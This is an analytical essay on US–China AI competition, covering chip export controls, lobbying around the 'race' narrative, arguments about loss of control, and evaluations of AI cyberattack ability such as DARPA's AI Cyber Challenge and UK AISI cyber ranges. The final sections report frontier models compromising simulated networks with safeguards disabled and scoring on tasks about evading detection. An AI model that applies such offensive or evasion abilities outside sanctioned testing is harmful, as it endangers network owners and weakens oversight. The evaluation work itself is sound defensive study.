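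After 2023 Chinese companies couldn't buy the best chips, but it seemed they could legally rent them in other countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading chip importers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The November 2026 rule requires a licence to supply a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. That is the computing power of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule can also cover chips already installed abroad, if a data centre later rents them to Chinese companies on that scale. The bureau maintains that such rentals have been illegal since 2023.

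### Chips, minerals and models in China

China was already expanding its chip industry before the United States restricted exports of chips such as the H100. In 2014 the Chinese government set out to build a world-leading industry in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030. American exports of chipmaking tools to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service.

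China increased its state funding for chips after the American controls. Its main state chip fund, the Big Fund, raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014 and 204 billion in 2019. Its third round, in May 2024, raised 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), about as much as the first two together. Beijing was already trying to build up its chip industry before the controls, but they probably gave it a reason to spend more.

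Chinese chipmakers also gained customers and investors. Nvidia's share of China's market for AI server chips fell from about 95% in 2022 to 55% in 2025, when Chinese companies held 41%, according to *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026). These figures come from a small news site and need confirmation. Moore Threads, a graphics chip company founded by a former Nvidia executive, raised $1.13 billion when it listed in Shanghai in December 2025, and its shares rose by 500%, according to *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2025).

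Beijing discouraged purchases from Nvidia. After Washington approved the H20, Chinese regulators raised security concerns about it and effectively blacklisted another Nvidia chip. This suggests that they valued independence more than short-term computing power. The Congressional Research Service suggests they may also have been bargaining for better chips.

China's clearest retaliation has been to restrict mineral exports. On 3 December 2024, a day after the United States announced new controls on memory chips and chipmaking tools, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024), a memo from the same day, noted the quick response. The two countries later traded concessions. In spring 2025 the United States required licences for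 exports of chip design software to China, and in July it lifted the requirement after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American companies.

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on its own technology. The draft covers 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. It would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents for defence and critical infrastructure, according to Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. Exporters would need licences for certain models that have at least 2 trillion parameters, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, or that rank in the world's top ten on measures such as performance.

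ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one part of the rules took effect immediately, requiring companies to register any export of the listed technologies in advance, including exports already under way. ChinaTalk thinks Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license.

The draft exempts open-source technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for future open-source exports (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026). Beijing would still have more say over whether European users get the next Chinese models.

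### DeepSeek and the American reaction

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many people quoted a training cost of under $6 million, but that figure covers only the final training run of R1's base model and excludes earlier research and chip purchases. DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, the chip designed to comply with the first American limits. Critics of the controls could say that a Chinese company had nearly caught up despite them, and supporters could reply that it had used chips the first limits failed to block.

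On 27 January Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any American company, according to Dodge and Hochberg (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They disclose that an AI model largely wrote that part of their paper. Investors feared that if good models needed fewer chips, Nvidia would sell fewer. If they had expected an arms race, a rival's surprise success should have made them more confident in Nvidia as a supplier of chips.

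American politicians did treat DeepSeek as a rival. President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. In April a House of Representatives committee accused the company of spying and evading export controls, and the administration imposed the H20 licence requirement around the same time. But Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan by OpenAI and its partners to build data centres, on 21 January, about a day after R1 came out, so the plan can't have been a reply to the model.

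DeepSeek's success also wasn't clearly the work of the Chinese state. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin writes that neither the Chinese nor the American government knew much about the company's advances before January 2025. Graylin has spent 35 years building technology businesses in China for American companies, and favours narrower controls.

### Company money and government money

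Most of the American money comes from companies. The first two rows below are Stanford HAI's totals for private funding rounds, and the third is companies' capital spending, which includes some buildings and equipment unrelated to AI.

| What the figure counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Private funding for AI companies, 2024 | $109 billion | $9 billion |
| Private funding for AI companies, 2025 | $286 billion | $12 billion |
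| Capital spending by large technology companies | About $250 billion in 2024, $400 billion in 2025 and a forecast $700 billion in 2026 (Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) | 380 billion yuan, or $53 billion, over three years from 2025 (Alibaba's plan alone) |
| Government money for chips | $39 billion in factory subsidies under a 2022 law | More than $150 billion over many years |

The rows overlap, so adding them together could count the same money twice. For example, a start-up may spend its funding on renting a data centre that Microsoft has built. Graylin puts American companies' commitments higher, at more than $800 billion a year for 2025 to 2027. That is hard to reconcile with what the four largest spenders reported for 2025, even allowing for smaller companies.

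Legis1 takes the Chinese government figure from an August 2026 Congressional Research Service report on older kinds of chips, which go into cars and household appliances, so much of that money probably did little for AI. The $184 billion that Chinese government funds put into AI companies between 2000 and 2023 is more relevant to AI, but it averages less than $8 billion a year.

American private funding grew to 2.6 times its 2024 level in one year, while Chinese private funding grew by a third. If Chinese investors were responding to American ones, their response was weak. Beijing may have responded with state money instead, but there are no comparable annual figures for 2024 to 2026 to measure how much.

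### Rivalry, profit and older plans

The official evidence for claim 1 is strongest on the controls themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) states that the controls mainly aim to slow China's development of advanced AI and impair its effort to build an independent chip industry. The United States very likely would not have adopted these rules without China, and Beijing's ban on mineral exports was very likely a response to them.

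Graylin says that neither country's July 2025 AI action plan mentions the other, but Dodge and Hochberg count two references to China in the American plan and give page numbers. That plan's title, *Winning the Race*, also implies an opponent.

The H200 decision is hard to explain as part of an arms race, because a government that regarded these chips as decisive weapons would be unlikely to allow their sale to its rival in return for a 25% payment. The administration's argument was about commercial competition. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem, and Trump reportedly based the decision partly on progress by Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. On this view, every Nvidia chip sold in China takes a customer from Huawei. Rivalry with China still influenced the decision, but it was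 rivalry over sales, and it led Washington to loosen a control.

Profit explains most of the spending by American companies. They compete with one another for customers, and their spending kept rising through 2025 and 2026 while Washington tightened and loosened its rules. Although *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* (Capri, 2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma in military AI, it attributes much of the race to competition among companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Rivalry with China may still help these companies win government support, and some critics regard the race as a political story that serves the companies' interests.

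China's October 2026 draft has several plausible causes. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and to keep AI under human control. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, saw the draft as a response to Western countries' demands for sovereignty over AI and other technologies. It may also be retaliation, since Washington had briefly restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models four months earlier. Beijing retaliated this way in 2020, when it added algorithms to the same list after Trump threatened to ban TikTok. But the new draft also covers solar power and biotechnology, where China increasingly leads, so China probably also wants commercial leverage.

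When the Chinese draft came out, Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, predicted in The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026) that the United States would respond with restrictions of its own. Washington released the rule on rented computing exactly a month later, but it would probably have done so without the draft. It had promised a replacement for the Diffusion Rule since May 2025, and officials explained in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that they were closing a way round existing controls.

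Claim 1 is thus largely true of export restrictions and partly true of China's chip programme, but the evidence for it is weak for spending by American companies, which involves the largest sums. In Richardson's model, most of that spending belongs in the constant g rather than in the term for reaction to a rival. Europeans who hope that a truce between Washington and Beijing would slow data centre construction are likely to be disappointed.

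### Whether the controls slowed China

Supporters of the controls can quote Chinese companies. American senators cited DeepSeek as saying in December 2025 that the lack of advanced American-designed chips was its "single biggest impediment", according to Lokmat Times' *Trump’s chip export move to China sparks bipartisan outcry* (2025). Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said that the rule on rented computing "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Chinese companies also asked for 3.4 million foreign chips in six months, so they evidently don't think domestic chips are good enough or can't get enough of them.

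John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, disputes that Huawei has caught up. In The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*, he attributes Huawei's gains to a chip it obtained illegally from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers through shell companies. He expects its next chip, made entirely in China, to be worse.

Huang argued that restrictions on Nvidia would only benefit Chinese firms such as Huawei. He had billions of dollars at stake, but others with less to gain largely agree. In *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, the think tank CSIS finds that progress towards the American goals has been limited, while China's drive for self-reliance has clearly accelerated. Graylin also sees China developing its own chips faster, though he puts them one to two generations behind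 the most advanced Western ones.

Nvidia's falling market share in China is limited evidence of Chinese progress, because Washington had barred Nvidia's best products and Beijing was discouraging purchases of the rest. Chinese chips could therefore win customers without being very good. China's chip factories also still rely on foreign machines. GuruFocus' *U.S. Eyes New Chip Export Limits After $38 Billion China Sales Surge* cites a House committee's finding that Chinese chipmakers bought $38 billion of advanced tools in a year, because Japanese and Dutch rules allowed sales that American rules forbade. Direct American exports of such tools to China fell to $4.2 billion in 2024.

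Both sides can be right, since the controls may leave China short of computing power for several years and also bring forward the date when it no longer needs Nvidia. Which effect matters more depends on how soon AI becomes powerful enough to change the balance between states. Supporters of strict controls tend to expect this soon, so they see even a short delay as valuable.

The gap between the two countries' best models appears to be small. Graylin put it at two to three months in spring 2026, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14 months, but doesn't explain the method. Stanford HAI also reported a small gap, 2.7%, for March 2026. According to The Straits Times, Chinese start-ups made significant further progress that summer. Such comparisons usually cover only models that outsiders can test, so they may miss stronger ones that American developers have not released.

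Even if the gap is small, China may still depend on American technology. The Indian Express reports on a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models, suggesting that their developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Washington has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. Dodge and Hochberg say DeepSeek almost certainly also trained on the outputs of Western models. Graylin replies that most AI companies learn from each other's models in this way, and that researchers in China now publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers.

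The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, by Epoch AI's count. A follower can narrow the gap in model quality with less compute because it can copy methods that others have already discovered, but it is harder to match the number of models the leader can run. A country whose best model is three months behind may be able to run far fewer copies at once, which is a serious disadvantage if the copies are searching millions of programs for flaws.

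## The dispute over whether China is racing

American chip controls make the most sense if China is trying to build the most powerful AI before the United States does. Many politicians in Washington assume that it is. Critics reply that American companies did much to spread this idea, and that Beijing mainly wants AI for economic growth. If the critics are right, claim 1 is wrong about the kind of AI that alarms people most, though the two countries could still compete in AI sales and military uses of AI.

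### "Winning the Race" and the fight over state laws

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), quotes the plan's opening claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Under the plan, officials are to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, and one section covers countering Chinese influence in international bodies, according to the copy in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

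The part on deregulation doesn't mention China, however. It gives "global leadership" as the reason for cutting red tape, and calls for agencies to limit AI funding for states whose AI rules might make the money less effective. Supporters made the connection to China themselves. In *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), a White House collection of tributes, the American Innovators Network, which represents smaller technology companies, praised the plan as action against China's growing influence.

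Supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws cited competition with China more directly. The House of Representatives passed the moratorium in May 2025 as part of Trump's tax bill. The head of one technology trade group called it important in the race against China, and advertisements warned against letting China gain an advantage. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate commerce committee, said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, without European-style regulation. The moratorium was the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Trump's technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios also supported it.

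Opponents of the moratorium included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Many worried about children, consumers and musicians. Cruz offered to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some child safety laws, but the deal collapsed. When he withdrew the offer, he named China among those who "hated the moratorium", according to Brown and O'Brien's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (2025). On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill, with Cruz in the majority.

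Almost the whole Senate resisted the race argument in this vote, although one of its critics, Abiri (2025), describes it in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* as nearly irresistible once politicians equate leadership in AI with national security. The margin probably exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium. Hours before the vote, it had looked as if the moratorium might survive, and senators had little reason to defend it once the deal collapsed.

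The Trump administration then tried to do much the same without Congress. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. A White House framework and a proposed statement from the Federal Trade Commission followed in 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. In Congress, a bipartisan draft in June would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). But one of its two sponsors is now rewriting the bill so that stronger state laws survive.

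Politicians also cite China when they want more regulation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push by both parties for stricter chip export controls after the scandal around Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

### Who spread the story

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation by the AI policy publication Transformer, is the most detailed account of the lobbying. It traces American fears to 2017, when China's State Council set a goal for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Companies and investors soon began to cite China when they wanted something from the US government.

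| Who cited China | What they wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman of OpenAI, 2017 | Billions in government funding | One official concluded that it was a sales pitch |
| Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI | More military spending on AI | The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Scale won a $249 million deal |
| A campaign paid for by the investors Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 | Defeat of a Californian bill that required safety tests for powerful models | The governor vetoed it |
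| Dario Amodei of Anthropic | Tighter controls on chips for China | Biden tightened them; Trump has tightened some and loosened others |
| Nvidia and David Sacks | Looser controls on chips for China | Trump allowed sales of the H20 and H200 |

OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House mentions China more than 30 times and refers to it in every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules on training data.

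This is good evidence that people used China to argue for things that would have benefited them anyway. It doesn't show that they were wrong about China, and Transformer accepts that some of them sincerely believed what they said. The race story also doesn't determine policy by itself, since Anthropic used it to argue for restricting chip sales and Nvidia used it to argue for allowing them.

Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded research groups that appear to have shaped Biden's chip controls. This probably makes the investigation more credible, because it criticises a story that the funder's money helped to spread.

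### What China seems to want

Chinese plans and spending are a better guide to whether China is racing. Transformer examined the AI+ Initiative of August 2025, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, and found no mention of artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. The initiative aims to use AI throughout industry to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, China promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Even this may be a weaker commitment to AGI than it seems, because the Chinese term for AGI is closer in meaning to "general-purpose AI". China's top economic planning body compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

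China's actions also suggest that it is not racing to build AGI. The Chinese government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would need. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that say they want to build AGI, had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

But Chinese companies may be holding back because they have to. Kwan Yee Ng, of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for developers with fewer advanced chips and less capital. If so, their restraint is weak evidence of what they would do with more chips. It may also be hard to tell from the government's behavior whether it doesn't want to race or can't yet do so.

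American claims about Chinese regulation are easier to check. In January 2025 Sacks criticised Biden's order on AI safety for restraining American companies without asking whether China would do the same, and added "Obviously not". But China has had binding rules for public generative AI services since 2023, including security assessments. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, reports that the rules delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months. They are partly about political control, since they require services to respect "core socialist values". Abiri also finds that Beijing dropped a general licensing requirement from the final version, and that this is widely seen as a way to help Chinese companies compete. By March 2025, 346 services had registered.

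Chinese leaders talk about AI as a contest. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. In April 2025 he called AI a strategic technology and told officials to master high-end chips and basic software, but also warned of unprecedented risks. Gao Wen, a leading computer scientist, wrote in the party newspaper *People's Daily* that AI was a commanding height in the competition between major powers. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have said they want to build AGI.

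The Chinese military also wants AI. China's 2019 defence white paper predicted that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon, and the United States cited Chinese military modernisation when it introduced its chip controls. But an army can use AI to recognise targets, plan supplies or break into networks without trying to build superintelligence. Military programmes are therefore weak evidence of a race to superintelligence, though they are strong evidence of military competition.

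Intentions can also be hidden, and they can change. As Abiri notes, outsiders can't observe policy debates in Beijing and have to infer what leaders want from public messages and successive versions of the rules. A government with a secret superintelligence project might well publish the same AI+ Initiative. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the Communist Party would "wake up to AGI". The public evidence suggests it hadn't done so by spring 2026, but this could change faster than a country can build data centres. Countries that prepare only for China's declared aims are therefore taking a risk.

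### Several contests under one name

China and the United States could therefore be racing in chips and military AI without racing to superintelligence. The phrase "arms race" obscures this because it covers target recognition for drones, hacking tools, chatbots and a hypothetical superintelligence. These offer different prizes, and most have no finish line. Arbel and Tokson find no event that would end the competition in AI as the Moon landing ended the space race.

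They also argue that the leader in AI often helps its rivals advance. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about the method but had shown that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Rivals can also train a model on another model's answers. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

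Abiri supports this with test results from Stanford's AI index. On a website where users compare models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. The MMLU result probably overstates how much the gap in ability closed, because top models were approaching the maximum score, which left little room for a difference. Stanford's figure of 2.7% for March 2026 also suggests the gap had stopped closing.

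Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that a few countries have kept their lead for decades in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, both of which depend on factories and practical skill. AI that improves itself might also create a lasting lead. They doubt it will, because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity, but they are forecasting a process that has barely begun.

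Even a six-month lead could matter in cyberattacks, because an attacker can do a lot of damage in that time. For Europe, rapid copying weakens the argument that anyone who falls behind now will stay behind, but it also means new attack tools may soon reach other states and criminals.

### Why racing might not pay

Even if the US and China are racing to superintelligence, perhaps neither should want to. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that such a race would expose both countries to three risks.

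**Losing.** At most one country can win, and it might not be the United States.

A race would speed up the automation of weapons and leave less time for decisions in a crisis. States can count missiles but can't easily measure AI capability, so both sides might enter a conflict expecting to win. One side might also fear that the other's AI would soon be able to find its nuclear submarines, and strike first. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that a race would lead to war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear power's data centres would be extremely dangerous.

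**Loss of control.** Researchers haven't yet solved the alignment problem, which is how to ensure that a very capable AI pursues the goals its designers intend. A race would leave less time and money for solving it and make each side more secretive. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers gave at least a 50% chance that AI that seeks power for itself would emerge by 2043.

Some evidence already suggests that believing in a race makes officials more willing to accept the risk of imperfectly aligned AI. Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, ordered the military to adopt AI quickly and said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment".

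Aschenbrenner draws the opposite conclusion from the danger, arguing that a large lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and use the time for safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes both that China would let itself fall hopelessly behind without attacking and that Washington would use its lead for safety, in which the Trump administration has shown little interest. The second objection seems stronger, because a company or government under pressure can find a reason to use the lead for something else.

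The three risks don't support restraint equally well. The risk of losing is a reason to stay out of a race only if the rival stays out too. If China were already racing, fear of losing would push the United States to go faster, so the factual dispute about China is central to the argument. Loss of control, by contrast, would harm both countries whoever was ahead, so Rendall and colleagues think each would gain by sharing its safety research with the other. They cite a Cold War precedent, in which the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

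Their argument is about superintelligence, so it gives Europe little reason to avoid building ordinary data centres or using AI to find flaws in software.

### Whether belief in a race can start one

Rendall and colleagues don't think China is clearly racing now, but they warn that it may feel forced to if the American account of a race becomes widely accepted. Arbel and Tokson think this could happen through a security dilemma, in which each round of investment would seem to confirm that the race was real all along.

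For that to happen, Chinese leaders would have to hear the story, take it seriously and change their plans. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the American plan came out in July 2025. A Chinese participant there said that the plan's opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it comes from someone closer to the Chinese debate than most American commentators are.

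There is less evidence that China has changed its plans. Beijing issued the AI+ Initiative a month after the American plan and the Five-Year Plan eight months after it, and neither made reaching superintelligence first a national goal. The claim that China is racing also long predates the American plan. Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", but Transformer still found no such effort in 2026.

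Beijing has reacted much more clearly to what Washington does than to its talk of a race. It increased state funding for chips after the US imposed export controls, and Xi's instruction to master high-end chips came two and a half years after the first controls. The evidence so far therefore supports a narrower warning, that a country denied a technology will try harder to make its own. Talk of a race has probably changed policy more in Washington than in Beijing, since it helped justify the repeal of Biden's safety order.

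The United States has not ruled out cooperating with China on AI. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. Around the same time, however, Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

### How to tell a race from ordinary competition

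Since leaders' words are unreliable, it helps to decide in advance which actions would count as evidence. Rendall and colleagues look for secrecy and technology controls as strict as those of the nuclear arms race and don't find them. They also take the H200 sales as a sign that Washington hasn't consistently raced. The table lists other signs.

| What to watch | In a race to superintelligence | In ordinary competition | Late 2026 |
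|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | A government gathers chips for one project | Companies buy and rent their own | Mostly companies, in both countries |
| Chip sales to the rival | None at any price | Sales for profit | Washington has approved the H200 but restricted large-scale rentals |
| Openness | Developers stop publishing models and methods | Developers publish to attract users | Chinese companies still publish strong models, but Beijing has proposed export controls |
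| Money | Spending continues without hope of profit | Spending follows expected revenue | Mostly expected revenue in the United States; less clear in China |
| Safety rules | Governments drop them because of the rival | Domestic politics decides | Washington has cut federal rules, but the Senate refused to block state laws; China requires security assessments |

Most of these signs still point to ordinary competition, but the technology controls of October and November 2026 brought both countries a little closer to a race.

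Any single sign of racing can be misleading. Companies keep secrets from domestic competitors as well as from foreign governments, and OpenAI would have had commercial reasons to hide how o1 worked even if China had no AI industry. The most convincing evidence would be a costly decision that makes no commercial sense and comes soon after a move by the rival country. For example, if Beijing ordered Alibaba and Tencent to hand over their best chips to a state laboratory a few weeks after an American breakthrough, the order would be very hard to explain except as part of a race.

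## Tests of AI as attacker and as defender

Even a lead of a few months in AI could be dangerous if the newest models can break into networks that last year's defences protect. Claim 3, that only AI can counter AI-enabled attacks, depends on what defenders can do against them. Researchers have learned much more about attack than about defence. They have tested AI in both roles on real software with added flaws and on simulated networks, where they can repeat the same attack under known conditions.

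### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams had built systems that search software for flaws and write patches without human help. The organisers planted flaws in 54 million lines of real open-source code, which let them count how many of those flaws the systems missed.

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
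|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 37% | 86% (54 of 63) |
| Planted flaws patched | 25% | 68% (43 of 63) |

These figures, from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), combine all the teams' results, so a single system may have done much worse. Older accounts, including DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, give 77% and 61% for the final because the organisers first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63.

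The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and each successful task cost about $152, whether it was a patch, a proof that a flaw exists or an assessment of a bug report. The $152 probably leaves out computing costs other than language models. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models in the final, which would pay for about 2,400 successes at that price. That seems too many for seven systems and 63 planted flaws. The $82,000 spent on language models alone would pay for about 540. Even at four times the price, the work would be cheap, since companies sometimes pay hundreds of thousands of dollars for a report of a single flaw.

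The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and six in C programs. Maintainers independently found and fixed one of the C flaws around the same time. The teams supplied patches for 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C flaws.

The two best teams combined language models with older methods such as fuzzing, which feeds a program unusual inputs until something breaks. Theori, in third place, relied mostly on models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. Developers have since released far more capable models, so the 2025 scores are a poor guide to what AI can find or repair now. DARPA offered the finalists a further $1.4 million for using their systems on important open-source software, and by March 2026 they had found 83 vulnerabilities, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

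The challenge had no attackers, and it compared the systems only with one another. Its results are good evidence that AI can write patches quickly and cheaply, but someone still has to check and install each patch, which can take far longer than 45 minutes.

### The UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, tests frontier models, often before their release. It first questioned models in chats, then gave them capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden "flag". *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), by one of the institute's researchers, explains that these challenges are too simple and unrealistic for advanced AI and represent defensive monitoring poorly. A real intruder usually has to get through many computers in turn. The institute therefore built cyber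 ranges, which are simulated networks where a model can attempt a whole attack.

The Last Ones simulates a company network with about 20 computers in four sections. Its designers built in a 32-step attack, from exploring the network to taking it over, and estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI records how many steps a model completes and how often it reaches the end. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Zero Energy, the hardest range so far, has no built-in attack route. A model succeeds only if it gains administrative control of a fictional company's research network.

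| Report, 2026 | Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

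Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports two completed runs for GPT-5.5. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, which gives the May results, reports three. With only ten runs per model, differences this small mean little, and even the rise from three completed runs to six could be luck.

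The jump on Zero Energy is much too large for that. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones in a comparison described in The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, but it failed every attempt at Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra then solved all eleven runs it finished, and an infrastructure fault stopped a twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, but it could still fail sometimes, since a model with an 80% success rate would succeed in twelve straight runs about once in 15 tries.

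Successful runs also became cheaper and faster. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run cost $429 and took 42.6 hours, while GPT-6.2 Astra's cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI had spent five months building and securing the range. It had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

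An attacker can also get better results from the same model by running it for longer. In the April tests, Mythos Preview's performance kept improving up to the limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and AISI expected further gains from a higher limit. Computing power therefore helps attackers directly, as well as helping developers train better models.

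### Missing defenders and a setup error

Zero Energy was better protected than the earlier ranges. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The computers ran automatic protection software, and administrators had a dedicated workstation. The models succeeded anyway, which is some evidence that good conventional protection isn't enough if nobody is watching the network.

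No security team, human or AI, investigated alarms or shut the intruder out in the Zero Energy test. The Last Ones had no such team either, and a model lost no points there for actions that would have set off alarms. On Zero Energy, AISI had turned off one of Windows' security features because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked patches issued since September 2026. The network was also small and had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old equipment. Forgotten equipment usually makes an attacker's job easier, so many real companies are weaker than Zero Energy in this respect.

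A setup error made the test easier than AISI had intended. The error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start, though no login details, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI calls this starting position "assumed compromise". The results are therefore better evidence of what the models can do once partly inside a network than of whether they could get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.

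AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the institute had disabled the safeguards that normally stop the public from using the models for attacks. The institute still considers its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That reasonably describes the models' ability, because better tools or a human guide could improve their results, but a company with a good security team may face less danger than the findings suggest.

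Another tester's results suggest that a security team might have made a difference. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52% of tasks about evading detection, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was therefore hardly better than its predecessor at staying hidden, despite the jump from no solutions to a perfect record on Zero Energy. It also failed to break into Irregular's fully hardened targets, so the term "hardened" evidently covers very different levels of protection.

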